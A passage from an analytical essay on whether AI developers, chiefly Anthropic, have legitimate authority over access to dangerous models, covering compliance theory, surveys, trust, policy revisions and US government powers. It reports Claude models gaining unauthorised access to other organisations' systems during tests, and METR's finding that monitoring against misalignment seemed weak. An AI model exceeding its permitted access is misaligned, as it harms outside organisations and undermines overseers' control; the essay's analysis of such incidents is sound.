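| Consent of democratic states | Continuing agreement by democracies that respect their citizens' rights | Government testers gave advice, but no government had to agree |
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent violation of basic human rights | No obvious violation |
| Comparative benefit | Benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed | Partners found many flaws, but nobody tried another arrangement |
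| Integrity | Conduct that broadly matches stated goals and procedures | Mostly met, although outsiders got in on the first day |
| Openness to revision | Outsiders can learn enough to challenge the institution's goals and whom it answers to | A detailed technical report, but no right to contest the choice of partners |

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more fully it meets the criteria of moral acceptability, benefit and integrity, though none is a strict requirement. They think an institution normally needs the consent of democratic states, but that this consent isn't enough, partly because a weak country may join a body only to avoid being shut out. A company should arguably face a stricter standard than the World Trade Organization because it can profit from its own rulings. Even by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, Anthropic did poorly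 on consent and openness to revision, though it did well on benefits.

### An inequality for compliance

Whether a developer passes such a test may have little effect on what people do. Hurd distinguishes three reasons why a state might obey an international rule: it fears punishment, it gains from obeying, or it believes the rule is legitimate and so ought to be obeyed. All three can operate at once, and a simple inequality combines them. An actor complies when

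*expected sanction + benefit + felt obligation > cost of complying*

The expected sanction is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Felt obligation is harder to express in money, but one can define it as the smallest payment that would persuade the actor to break the rule if nobody were watching and the actor gained nothing else from keeping it.

Suppose a developer lets security firms use a model only on software whose owners have agreed. The rule costs each of three invented firms 10,000 dollars a month in lost work. The figures below are in thousands of dollars a month.

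| Firm | Expected sanction | Benefit | Felt obligation | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Birch | 1 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 10 |
| Cedar | 2 | 1 | 12 | 15 | 10 |

All three firms comply, but Alder is mainly afraid of losing its account, and Birch follows the rule because its clients pay extra for firms that do. The firms' conduct looks the same from outside, so the developer might conclude that its customers respect its authority.

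The three would respond differently to changes in circumstances. If the developer stopped checking, Alder's total would fall to 3 and it would break the rule, while the other two would still comply. If clients stopped paying extra, Birch would break it. If both happened, only Cedar would still comply. If Cedar came to believe that the developer had made the rule only for publicity, it might no longer feel obliged to comply, which would reduce its total to 3 without affecting Alder or Birch.

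Even someone who knew the sanctions and benefits exactly would learn only that felt obligation is greater than the cost minus those two amounts. For Cedar, that means more than 7. For Alder, it means more than minus 4, which is uninformative because the sanction and benefit already cover the cost. To measure Cedar's obligation, an experimenter would have to remove the sanction and benefit, then raise the cost of complying until Cedar stopped complying, at 12.

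Another approach is to keep the rule the same and change who issues it. If firms followed a regulator's rule more often than a developer's identical rule, the reason might be that they saw the regulator as more legitimate. The experimenter would first have to rule out that the firms expected harsher punishment from the regulator.

Feeling obliged to follow a rule changes what people do only when their other reasons for following it don't outweigh the burden of doing so. It will therefore have little effect on compliance when a developer enforces the rule with a filter, and more when the developer can't check compliance, as with a promise not to share what the model finds.

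Hurd would object to treating obligation as one more amount in a sum. He argues that an actor that accepts a rule as legitimate comes to see its own interests differently, so it no longer feels a conflict between interest and duty. The inequality still works if "cost" means only what the actor would lose in money or convenience, but Hurd's objection explains why people who follow a rule out of conviction may not feel that they are giving anything up. Thomas (2013), writing about international law, also separates legitimacy from habit. A firm that complies out of habit never does the calculation, and it will look like Cedar until something interrupts its routine.

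### Looking for obligation in states and companies

Hurd considered five kinds of evidence that states feel bound by a rule. Researchers can count how often states comply, ask them why they comply, study their excuses when they don't, see whether others defend an institution under threat, or show that fear and self-interest can't explain the pattern. None of these is conclusive. Any of the three motives could produce a high rate of compliance, as the invented firms show, and leaders who explain their decisions have reasons to appear either principled or tough.

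He relied mainly on the last method and applied it to sovereignty, the rule that states should not interfere in each other's territory. States mostly take this rule for granted, and he thought this fitted poorly with a theory that they constantly calculate whether to break it. His argument assumes that a state can feel an obligation in roughly the way a person does, which he admitted is contentious.

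Felt obligation is also hard to attribute to a company, because only the people in it have feelings. A bank's compliance officer, for example, can turn a personal sense of duty into a policy that binds thousands of colleagues, so the obligation may last longer in the company than in any one employee. But a new chief executive can quickly abolish the policy. Most of the direct evidence concerns individuals, so it will probably predict the behaviour of a model's users better than that of banks or governments.

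### Tyler's Chicago study and the problem of cause

In spring 1984, the psychologist Tom Tyler telephoned 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents and asked how often they broke everyday laws and what they thought of the police and courts. A year later he interviewed 804 of them again, chosen at random. *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), a review of Tyler's book on the study, reports that 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second had dealt with the police or courts over something in which they had a stake. Tyler used those groups to examine how such an experience changed people's views.

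Tyler found that people's own morality and their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities mattered most for compliance. That belief depended strongly on how fair people thought the procedures were, and they cared about having a chance to give their side. In *Obeying the Law in America*, he explains that he compared these influences with the risk of punishment. He also notes that many Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or parking illegally. A user who shares a Claude account probably feels much the same, so personal morality will give a developer little help with that kind of rule, though it should help more with a rule against building a biological weapon.

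Hamilton admired the study but warned that its analysis of change over time was the part that most needed repeating, because it used the most complicated statistics and the smallest samples. She also suspected that the study's conclusions might hold only in stable, prosperous democracies. People who are short of food may care more about who gets it than about being heard politely.

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised a more basic objection in 2017. The theory that grew out of Tyler's work holds that fair treatment by the police increases their legitimacy, which makes people more likely to obey the law (*Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, 2019). Nagin and Telep accepted that fair treatment, legitimacy and obedience are correlated but found no proof that one causes the next. People who rarely break the law have fewer unpleasant encounters with the police and may think well of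 them as a result. A person's upbringing or neighbourhood could also shape both their attitudes and their conduct.

A later update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reached a similar conclusion. It found encouraging evidence that training can change officers' attitudes and that some forms of community policing improve the public's view of the police, but neither result shows that people obeyed the law more. Posch is more favourable to the theory. His thesis concludes that most of the causal evidence fits it, and that a sense of duty to obey affects whether people comply, while a sense of shared values affects whether they cooperate.

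Fair treatment therefore probably improves what people think of an authority, but researchers know much less about how much this changes what they do. A developer that introduces a courteous appeals process should expect fewer complaints of unfairness, though it has less reason to expect fewer attempts to get round its filters. Even if the process did make users more obedient, that would not show that the company deserved their obedience. *The limits of procedural justice* likewise argues that police tactics that win compliance still need moral and legal scrutiny.

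Another difference is that Chicago residents can't choose another police force, whereas a customer who thinks a developer is unfair may leave instead of breaking its rules. A study that counted only rule-breaking would miss the customers who left.

### Announcing rules in an online forum

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports an experiment that avoids the main weakness of surveys. Matias worked with the volunteer moderators of r/science, a discussion forum on Reddit with about 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, software placed a notice of the rules at the top of some discussions but not others. The trial covered 2,190 posts and 18,264 comments by newcomers. The moderators who judged the comments had arranged not to see which discussions carried the notice, so it could not influence their judgement.

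Without the notice, newcomers followed the rules in their comments 52.5% of the time, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The notice raised that rate by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average.

On those averages, a set of discussions that would have attracted 100 comments from newcomers attracted 170. Comments that followed the rules rose from about 53 to 104, but comments that broke them also rose, from about 47 to 66. Moderators who want better conversation would welcome this result, but a developer trying to prevent dangerous requests might not, since a single successful request can do harm.

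Matias could observe only people who commented, so he couldn't tell whether the notice changed anyone's behaviour or attracted better-behaved people. Attracting better-behaved people could account for the whole effect. If the original 100 comments had broken the rules as often as before, the other 70 would have needed to follow them about 73% of the time to produce the same average.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of obligation from that of fear. The notice said that there were 1,200 moderators and that they would remove certain comments. In an early report on the results, Matias (2016) explained that posted rules work partly through the threat of deletion. In the inequality, the notice may have raised the expected sanction, felt obligation or both.

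Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested messages that carried little threat of enforcement. They showed 4,081 people an imitation social media feed, and some of these people first saw one of seven messages. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, and others appealed to empathy or reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The setting was artificial and the study measured a different outcome from Matias's, but the contrast suggests that his notice might not have worked without moderators.

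On the forum, as on an AI service, a private body sets the rules and most users are anonymous. An AI developer that displayed its rules clearly could expect fewer ordinary users to break them by mistake. The experiment offers little guidance on how a determined attacker would respond, and even less on how a foreign ministry would.

### Who the public wants to decide about AI

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person saw nine pairs, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

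People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, but only about 3 points more likely if governments wrote it. Both figures include the roughly 43% of pairs in which the two proposals were the same on the feature being measured. Without those pairs, people picked the proposal aimed at safety roughly 61% of the time and the one written by governments roughly 53% of the time.

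The preference for government also varied from place to place:

- **China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States:** people preferred government.
- **Brazil:** people slightly preferred technology firms.
- **India and South Africa:** people had no significant preference.

Across all countries, people favoured government for policing and war but had no clear preference about the workplace. Well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals favoured government more than other people did.

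The overall preference for government may be even less settled than it looks. It was 3 to 4 points stronger on the second and third topics each person saw than on the first, which implies that it was close to zero at the start. People may have needed time to form a view.

An earlier survey seems to point the other way. *Lost in Translation (2025)* describes a 2023 poll of 24,000 people in 21 countries by the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, in which people preferred AI companies to do the regulating. The difference suggests that many people have only a weak view on who should decide, and that wording and context can change their answer. It doesn't prove that opinion has turned against companies, because the earlier poll covered other countries and used a direct question.

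Public opinion is therefore only limited evidence that people reject private authority over AI. They care much more about whether rules make them safe than about who writes them. A developer that restricts a dangerous model could win approval even from people who would prefer a government to write the rules, and a government that forced the model's release could lose their approval.

The survey measured stated preferences about who should write regulations. It did not cover who should decide whether one company releases one model, or how people behave. The results for war and policing are probably a better guide to a model like Mythos than those for the workplace. Researchers could test whether perceived legitimacy changes behaviour more directly by describing the same restriction to all participants, attributing it at random to a developer, a regulator or both, and then giving participants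 a chance to break it unobserved.

### Did Anthropic have the right to choose?

Whatever the public thinks, Anthropic may or may not have had the right to decide who received Mythos Preview. The case against it runs as follows:

1. A model that finds and exploits flaws in critical software can protect or endanger people who have no dealings with its developer.
2. Whoever chooses the first recipients therefore decides how that protection and danger fall on the public.
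3. Only a body that the public has authorised and can hold to account has the right to make such a decision.
4. The public did not authorise Anthropic to choose and can't remove the people who did.
5. Anthropic therefore had no right to choose, even if it chose well.

Even a simple policy of giving defenders the model first requires Anthropic to make political judgements, not just a technical one about who could repair the most software. To an American company, the obvious defenders are those who maintain software that Americans use, while a Brazilian might think first of Brazil's cybersecurity agency. Some governments' agencies protect hospitals and also spy on dissidents, and Anthropic can't decide whether to help them just from knowing how the model works.

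A defender of the company could instead attack the fourth premise by arguing that Congress may have left the choice to developers, since it could have passed a law on access to dangerous models and did not. But Just Security notes that bills on frontier AI have repeatedly stalled in committee, and deadlock is poor evidence that legislators meant to authorise anyone. Congress also can't consent for people in other countries.

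The strongest reply challenges the third premise. After a train crash, a doctor who happens to be on board may decide whom to treat first, although no passenger elected her. Anthropic's defenders can argue in the same way:

1. Once Mythos Preview existed, every option open to Anthropic, including general release and deletion, would have spread risks and benefits among the public.
2. No public body had a procedure for making the choice.
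3. If nobody with authority can decide in time, whoever is able to act may do so, provided that those affected could reasonably accept the choice.
4. Giving the maintainers of critical software a head start was such a choice, and it did more good than the alternatives.
5. Anthropic was therefore justified in choosing.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that people may reasonably regard an institution as legitimate despite a serious defect if there is no feasible alternative, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if it has the means and the will to correct the defect.

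The comparison with the doctor is imperfect, because Anthropic built the model that created the need to choose. The company can answer that other developers would soon have built one too. No law required Anthropic to ask a group of governments to choose the partners, but it could have done so. That might have taken months, and some governments would have wanted to use the model for attack.

Justifying the decision by its results also has limits. Anthropic's partners found a great many flaws, but finding a flaw does not fix it, and nobody knows what other partners would have achieved. More importantly, people could judge the results only afterwards. Another developer that believes rapid general release would do the most good could offer the same justification, and the public would find out whether it was right only after the release. Just Security considers Anthropic's choice reasonable but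 still wants regulation, because the next company's choice might not be reasonable.

The reply justifies what Anthropic did in April, but it doesn't establish a right to rule, which for Buchanan and Keohane also gives other people a reason to follow an institution's rules, or at least not to interfere. The doctor may treat one passenger before another, though she can't forbid a second doctor to help someone she passed over. Anthropic was likewise entitled to keep an unsafe product off the market, but that doesn't mean a company outside Glasswing would wrong Anthropic by building its own model, or that a government would do wrong by setting up a better way to choose.

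An emergency also justifies acting alone only while it lasts. Once the US government had joined Anthropic in vetting organisations, the company could no longer claim that no public body was able to take part. Anyone defending a purely private choice after that would need an argument against involving the government, such as that officials might favour their allies.

### Transparency is not legitimacy

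Anthropic published a long technical report on Mythos Preview, including the reasons for its decision. This makes the decision easier to examine, but it can't by itself give the company the right to make it. Most people accept a jury's verdict even though the jury deliberates in secret, because they accept how the court chose the jurors and what the law allows them to decide.

For Buchanan and Keohane, accountability also requires people who can set standards for the institution, receive information about its conduct and penalise it when it falls short. Those people need the information in a form they can use and a motive to use it. If a developer writes its own standards and then reports that it has met them, readers learn something about its conduct but gain no power over it. It also matters whom an institution answers to. The World Bank has long answered to its largest donors, which does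 little for the people its projects affect.

Openness still provides useful evidence. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it. The buyer can reasonably suspect the worst. When a developer refuses all outside testing, customers and governments can draw a similar conclusion.

Secrecy about an unrepaired flaw is easier to defend than secrecy about who gets access, because publishing the flaw would help attackers. A developer could usually publish its criteria for choosing recipients, and its reasons for refusing an applicant, without revealing anything about the flaws. A rejected hospital could then see whether the developer had applied its criteria consistently, but it would still need someone outside the developer who could overturn the refusal.

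## Accumulated trust: how a developer's record affects responses

Accumulated trust is the expectation, based on a developer's record, that the developer will do what it says and make competent judgments. When Anthropic refuses a hospital's request, the hospital can seldom inspect the evidence behind the refusal, and nobody outside the company can reverse it. The hospital can, however, examine how Anthropic has behaved before.

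### Good intentions and competence

That expectation combines two beliefs. The first is that the developer has good intentions, so when it says it is restricting a model for safety, that is its real reason. The second is that the developer is competent enough to know which models are dangerous and to make its restrictions work. People can hold one belief without the other, just as a patient can trust a surgeon's intentions but doubt the surgeon's skill.

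A single event can strengthen one belief and weaken the other. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic found these in August, along with a fourth incident from January, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

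Anthropic's disclosure of the fourth incident is some evidence of good intentions, because a company that wanted to hide its failures would probably have kept quiet about it. The incident is also evidence of limited competence, because Anthropic took about seven months to notice that its model had broken into someone's system.

### Trust without the right to decide

A developer can have trust or legitimacy without the other. In Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a survey of 1,566 registered American voters, 54% named Google as the company they trusted for online search. Google would still have no right to decide which candidates' websites voters could find before an election, even though many of those respondents might expect it to choose honestly and well.

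Congress is in the opposite position. In the same survey, 83% distrusted it to regulate AI responsibly, but it has constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce, and a valid AI statute would bind even people who thought Congress incompetent. Many voters seem to accept this. Since 58% wanted more federal regulation of AI, at least 41% wanted it despite distrusting Congress to do it responsibly.

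The political scientist David Easton drew a related distinction in the 1960s and 1970s between specific and diffuse support for institutions. People give specific support when they approve of what an institution has just done. Diffuse support is a reserve of goodwill that leads them to put up with decisions they dislike, and Easton later divided it into trust and belief in legitimacy. A security firm that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing gives no specific support to that choice, but may still accept it without complaint if Anthropic has dealt fairly with the firm for years.

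Praise for a popular decision is a poor guide to how people will react to an unpopular one. Many people cheered when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, and some of them were angry when it weakened its safety policy that February.

### Learning from promises

A simple calculation shows how a record of promises can build trust. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Reliable developers keep costly promises 95% of the time, and unreliable ones keep them 60% of the time. After each promise, the observer updates the odds using Bayes' rule:

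*new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if reliable ÷ chance if unreliable)*

A kept promise multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58. Five in a row turn odds of 1 to 1 into about 9.95 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the developer then breaks a promise, the odds are multiplied by 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one eighth, and the probability falls to 55%. The developer would have to keep five more promises to get back to 91%.

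Almost any developer will keep a promise to publish a blog post about safety, because it takes little effort. If reliable developers keep such promises 99% of the time and unreliable ones 97%, a kept promise is only weak evidence that a developer is reliable.

| Record so far | Chance the developer is reliable: costly promises | Chance the developer is reliable: cheap promises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
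| One kept | 61% | 51% |
| Three kept | 80% | 52% |
| Five kept | 91% | 53% |
| Five kept, then one broken | 55% | 27% |

A developer would have to keep 113 easy promises without breaking any to earn as much trust as it would by keeping five hard ones. Breaking an easy promise is still damaging, because a reliable developer has little excuse for it.

Arguments about Anthropic's character often concern which of its actions required sacrifice. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions that seemed to conflict with the company's stated concern for safety. They included the weakened policy, a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law, and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later partly retracted, attributing the hacking incidents to misconfiguration. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices. Anthropic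 kept Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, and he thought it had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. He said its biology filters block so many legitimate requests that competitors use this as a selling point, and that it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even those operating through third countries. He conceded that the company could have handled the bill and the letter better.

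thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were real. They are better evidence than any number of statements about responsibility, though each could also have had a commercial motive, such as attracting staff who care about safety.

The calculation treats reliability as fixed, but a developer's incentives can change when it sells shares to the public. It doesn't distinguish a promise broken in bad faith from one that proved impossible to keep. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what the developer promised, but the dispute over Anthropic's policy was partly about what Anthropic had promised.

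### The February 2026 revision

The conditions for a pause had not arisen when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so nobody saw whether it would have kept that commitment when doing so was difficult.

Anthropic argued that a company that stops alone merely falls behind, but it also pointed to the ambiguity of its evidence. It had hoped that a model crossing a defined level of danger would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed that level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A pause based on this evidence might not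 have convinced anyone else.

According to Williams and Freund, the company also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would trigger expensive protections or a pause.

The old promise also had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach one of the danger levels without equivalent protections. On a literal reading, Anthropic had not promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

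Critics reply that people didn't understand the commitment this way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. That criticism is more damaging than the charge that Anthropic broke its word, because an exception in a footnote may answer that charge but does little for people who planned around the main text.

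Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* says Anthropic "quietly gutted" its main safeguard. "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the revision and published its reasons. The article argues more broadly that a company can rewrite its own rules when they become inconvenient, so it calls for outside bodies with binding powers, whose members the company doesn't choose.

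How far an observer's trust should fall after the revision depends on how they classify it. Someone who had become 91% confident that Anthropic was reliable, and who regards the revision as an ordinary broken promise, should fall to 55%. Someone who started at the same 91% but thinks that 50% of unreliable developers and 30% of reliable ones would have made the same change in those circumstances should fall only to 86%. The two can agree on what Anthropic did and still disagree about whether to believe its next promise.

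Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they warned that other developers might copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness that came with them. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, so the effect could be widespread.

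In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The goals are not binding, and the company judges its own progress towards them. thezvi concludes that the policy now depends on trust in Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. At least one strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external review. Still, anyone relying on a particular clause has reason to wonder how long it will last.

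The risk reports may be better evidence of good faith than the goals, because they can embarrass the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses disclosures in the August report, including that AI agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and that training put grading pressure on a model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write what the grader likes and make its reasoning less useful to people watching for bad behaviour. Anthropic would have looked better if it had left these disclosures out.

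### What outside reviewers found

A developer's report can show candour, but someone else has to judge whether its reasoning is sound. METR did this for Anthropic several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

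The October review concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It claimed that the company's models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally. It also claimed that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

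Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After they saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, its monitoring seemed weaker to them than the published evidence suggested.

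METR's agreement depends on the models' limited capability, so it is a poor reason to trust Anthropic's competence. The reassurance may not last long, and METR will need to check again as the models improve. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

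The way METR conducted the review is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions. Allowing such criticism to appear goes against the company's immediate interests, and acts of that kind ought to build trust. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check facts the company had left out.

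METR had much more access for its next assessment, and the public saw less of the results. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

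That is a plausible safety reason, and it also protects Anthropic's business. Outsiders who can't tell which motive mattered more have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk from the July models to be low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

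Employees who resign also provide evidence, which is credible because resigning is expensive. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes an essay in which Robinson argued that the companies were not nearly careful enough and that new rules would not be sufficient without a change of culture. Former employees may have grievances, and they describe only what they saw, but OpenAI can't easily dismiss Robinson's criticism because he used to explain its safety work to the public.

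### Whom the public trusts

Most people know nothing about METR or policy changelogs, and they have little trust in AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of American adults released in September, asked how much they trusted "the leaders of AI companies". 3% had a lot of trust and 21% had some, while 29% did not have much and 45% had none.

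Veleonis asked voters in May which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%, while 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unpopular despite the company's costly acts of caution. Voters with a negative view of him outnumbered those with a positive one by 33 percentage points, compared with 51 points for Sam Altman of OpenAI. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in telling companies that they have a problem, but Quinnipiac has no such interest and found a similar mood.

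People in some countries trust governments somewhat more. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries, conducted between February and May 2026. Respondents were asked how much they trusted China, the U.S. and the EU to regulate AI effectively.

| Government | Median share who trusted it, 2026 (12 countries) | Rank in 2025 (25 other countries) |
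|---|---|---|
| China | 43% | Third |
| United States | 35% | Second |
| European Union | 34% | First |

The change in order doesn't show that opinion moved towards China, because Pew asked in different countries each year. In both years most people trusted their own country to regulate AI. In 2026 the share was about 80% in Pakistan and Bangladesh, but around 40% or less in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

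General goodwill seems to influence these answers, as Easton would have expected. Few Peruvians can have studied Chinese AI law, yet 57% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view.

None of these surveys allows a clean comparison between companies and governments, so they don't show that Americans trust AI companies more than Congress. The 83% who distrusted Congress and the 59% who named no company were answering different questions, since a voter can distrust every company on a list and still say which is the least bad. Quinnipiac asked about company leaders in general, and Pew asked about the effectiveness of regulation.

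In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of American respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in September, found that people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves. They wanted companies and government to share the responsibility, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

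### Whether trust brings compliance

A good record could increase compliance in several ways. If a security team trusts Anthropic's judgement, it will believe that getting round a filter might help attackers, which gives it a reason not to try. It may also feel more obliged to follow rules it thinks Anthropic made in good faith. Trust also makes threats more effective. Customers will expect a developer known for doing what it says to close the accounts of those who break its rules, so some of the compliance that follows from trust comes from fear of punishment.

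Ordinary use of AI doesn't seem to require much trust. In the Veleonis survey, 60% of voters used AI tools rarely or never, so up to 40% used them more often. Only 24% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll had at least some trust in the industry's leaders. The samples differ, but many regular users evidently accept a developer's terms without trusting the people who run it. Usefulness and dependence explain their behaviour better than trust does.

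Trust should matter more when a developer has nothing to offer or withhold. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly, and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators as part of the effort. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it.

The companies had reasons other than Anthropic's reputation to support a slowdown, including several hacking incidents involving AI agents earlier in the year. Supporting a slowdown in public is also easy until someone has to delay a model. Anthropic's own position was awkward, because METR soon reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Most of that acceleration came before Amodei's call, so it doesn't show that he broke his word, but rivals could reasonably wait to see Anthropic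 slow down first. The episode shows that a developer can get competitors to say they agree, but it doesn't show whether trust had anything to do with it.

A reputation for caution may even make governments more likely to override a developer's decisions, because a credible warning about a dangerous technology gives them a reason to take charge of it. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Officials who thought this was publicity could ignore it, but Anthropic's record made the warning credible, and those who believed it had good reason to want a say in who received the model. The White House's opposition to wider access in April and the export controls of June are consistent with this.

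Those events have other explanations. Any model that could find thousands of software flaws would have interested officials, whoever had built it, and Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon. A fair test would need an equally capable model from a developer with a careless reputation. Anthropic also would not necessarily regard all such intervention as a defeat, since Amodei argued in June that government should have the power to block releases.

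Distrust can also bring intervention. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that distrust tends to produce demands for stricter regulation, as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and that in an emergency it can end a technology's use altogether, as when Germany closed its nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster. In both examples the disaster itself probably explains much of the response, but low trust left the industries with few defenders.

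Trust in a developer's competence and trust in its intentions have different effects, which helps explain how good and bad reputations could both leave it in control of its model. A government that doubts a developer's competence may dismiss its warnings, and one that trusts both its competence and its intentions may let it continue. A developer is most likely to lose control of a model when officials trust its technical judgement but doubt its willingness to act in their interest.

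## The home government: bargaining, punishment and override

In 2026 the US government valued Anthropic's technology but distrusted the company. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", then threatened to declare the company a risk to national security. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss how they might work together on Mythos. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

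### What the law lets a government do

| Tool | Effect on the developer | What US law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | It loses the government's business | Ordinary purchasing rules, with no finding of danger |
| Procurement exclusion | Contractors can't use its products in their government work either | A written finding of a supply-chain risk that milder measures can't reasonably reduce |
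| Export control | It needs a licence before it gives foreigners access | A technology that export law covers, and a risk of a kind the law names |
| Compelled production | It must accept the government's orders and fill them first | A presidential finding that national defence needs them |
| Licensing | It can't release a model without permission | A new statute, which Congress has not passed |

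The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main law on compelled production. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but didn't, so the case never tested whether the Act can force a developer to remove restrictions from a model. Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence, because Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order under the Act if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that a ban on certain uses doesn't count as a term of sale under those regulations.

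President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework instead of licensing. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The two uses Anthropic refused

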